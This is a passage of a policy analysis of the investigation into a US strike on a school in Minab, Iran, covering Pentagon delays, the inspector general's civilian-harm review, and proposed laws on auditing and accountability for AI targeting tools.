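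In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said his report had been nearly complete for several months. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed what appears to be a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, adds in its summary of the CNN story, *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), that the Pentagon had not launched the final phase, which was supposed to find the causes.

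Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers have told some staff that the Pentagon won't publish the main report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. This deadline is weak because the 30 days don't start until the investigation ends, and the Pentagon says it is ongoing.

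### The inspector general's review

On 13 May, the Pentagon's internal watchdog published a review of the department's 2022 plan for preventing and responding to civilian harm (DoD OIG, 2026). The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, two senior officials proposed deep cuts to the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The steering committee hadn't met since December 2024, many staff had left or moved to other jobs, and the Army had stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to open in October 2025.

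The inspector general warned that the department may no longer comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy rejected a recommendation to write a plan for complying with the law. The Joint Staff disputed several conclusions but, according to the inspector general, provided no further evidence.

The review assessed the plan and not any particular strike, so it can't establish that the cuts led to the Minab strike. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg offered more direct evidence. They said that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one and that nobody from such a team reviewed the school before the strike. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake, although mapping the civilians around a target is part of such a team's job.

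The missing database also makes it harder to find mistakes afterwards. The Intercept (2026) reports that, on the day the review came out, the top US commander overseeing the war said his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The database could have helped them check those reports. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre called the review a "whitewash" because he thought it played down the damage to the centre.

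### Judging a system by whether anyone can audit it

On 16 September, the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing called *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Military Times reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that the debate should not focus solely on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to also ask whether the system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He added that small changes to a statistical system's input can produce very different outputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

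Chapa's test has a clear advantage over a scale of autonomy because it applies to advisory software. A system that only recommends targets looks safe on most scales, even if nobody can later establish why it recommended one. But whether a language model passes the test depends on what "audit" means. If it means tracing the causes inside the model, no current language model passes, and the test amounts to a ban. If it means reconstructing the inputs, the outputs and what each person did, a language model can pass whenever the headquarters keeps a proper record. The second meaning is more practical, though it leaves the model's own error unexplained. Passing the test also doesn't make a system safe, since two airmen died in the Tornado shooting even though investigators could reconstruct it quite well afterwards.

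Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, asked how far the Pentagon is checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Investigating a random sample is better than investigating only the cases that reach the newspapers, which would miss unreported wrong targets. If investigators examined a random 300 of the 13,000 strikes and found no wrong targets, they could say with 95% confidence that wrong targets made up less than about 1% of all the strikes, which could still be up to 130.

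Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. The current rules don't specifically require this. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers, as it did with Minab.

Two bills introduced in the Senate in June, neither yet law, would make records compulsory. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) requires records of target data, "decision logic" and operators' actions detailed enough for a later review. It covers only weapon systems, so, like the Pentagon's directive, it might not apply to a model that drafts target nominations in a headquarters. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) explicitly covers software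 that fuses intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations. It requires logs good enough to support an investigation, but lets the Pentagon decide what they contain.

### Who answers for a mistake

A commander who orders a strike must take feasible precautions, whatever software her staff used. Schiff's bill would go further and hold a designated commander accountable for each engagement "regardless of the degree to which artificial intelligence contributed". This commander would be the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system.

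An officer who approved the site at Minab could become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human, who absorbs the blame. According to the officials, other people had set the deadline, kept the analyst's note in a separate system and cut the team that might have asked about the building. Some staff thought Maven would catch bad data, while Palantir thought that was the government's job. An inquiry that punished only the approving officer would leave these problems in place.

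A good reply to Elish is that if everyone shares the responsibility, nobody has much reason to fix anything, whereas a commander who knows she will answer for every strike has a strong reason to demand better tools. Before the war starts, she can ask how old the data is and what the software checks, and reject a product if the answers are unclear. Minab gives this reply some support. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and they have already caught some anomalies. A commander who had insisted on such a check a year earlier might well have got it.

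Holding a commander accountable works only if she can refuse the tool or delay the strikes. Otherwise, accountability gives her a reason to be afraid but no way to improve anything. Gillibrand's bill deals with this better than Schiff's because it would require the accountable person to have training in how the system fails, access to the basis for its important outputs where technically feasible, and the "practical ability" to pause or override it.

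People should also answer for the causes they control. In addition to the officer who approves the strike, a force can name one person responsible for keeping target data current, another for the software's settings and a third for the timetable and staffing. Some of these people may be politicians. DeCamp reports that Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that links the bombing of the school to his cuts in civilian-harm work. That link is an accusation, not a finding, but Hegseth, unlike the approving officer, could have changed the staffing.

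### Turning findings into changes

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. American forces hit about 12,000 more targets by early April, and the full report was still unpublished in October. An inquiry that slow can still assign responsibility, but its findings come too late to change how the campaign is conducted.

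A force therefore also needs a quick check, perhaps within 48 hours, that leaves blame aside and looks for the same fault in targets still in the queue. After Minab, those would have been the buildings that nobody had compared with a recent image. The commander could have held the strikes on those buildings and let the rest go ahead. It isn't publicly known whether Central Command did anything like this.

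The right change depends on what caused the error. If the data was old, ordinary software can block any building that nobody has checked against a recent image. Checking 1,000 buildings at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. If the deadline was too short, the commander should release targets slowly enough to give reviewers the time they need.

If the force had too few specialists, it can hire more or give them only the riskiest cases. One person who spends 80% of an eight-hour day checking targets can check about 38 at ten minutes each, so Central Command's single remaining specialist could not have checked the whole opening list in a day.

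Someone must also be responsible for acting on each finding. The inspector general's recommendations were still unresolved when the review came out, because the officials who had to act on them disagreed. An overseer should send each finding to the person who controls the pace, the software limit or the staffing, and set a date for a written answer. The overseer should also send it to a superior who can suspend the system if no answer arrives by that date.

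She can then test whether the change worked by adding the case to the planted errors. The file would describe a former barracks that has a football pitch in its yard but is still listed as military in the database. If reviewers approve the file, they need a different remedy.
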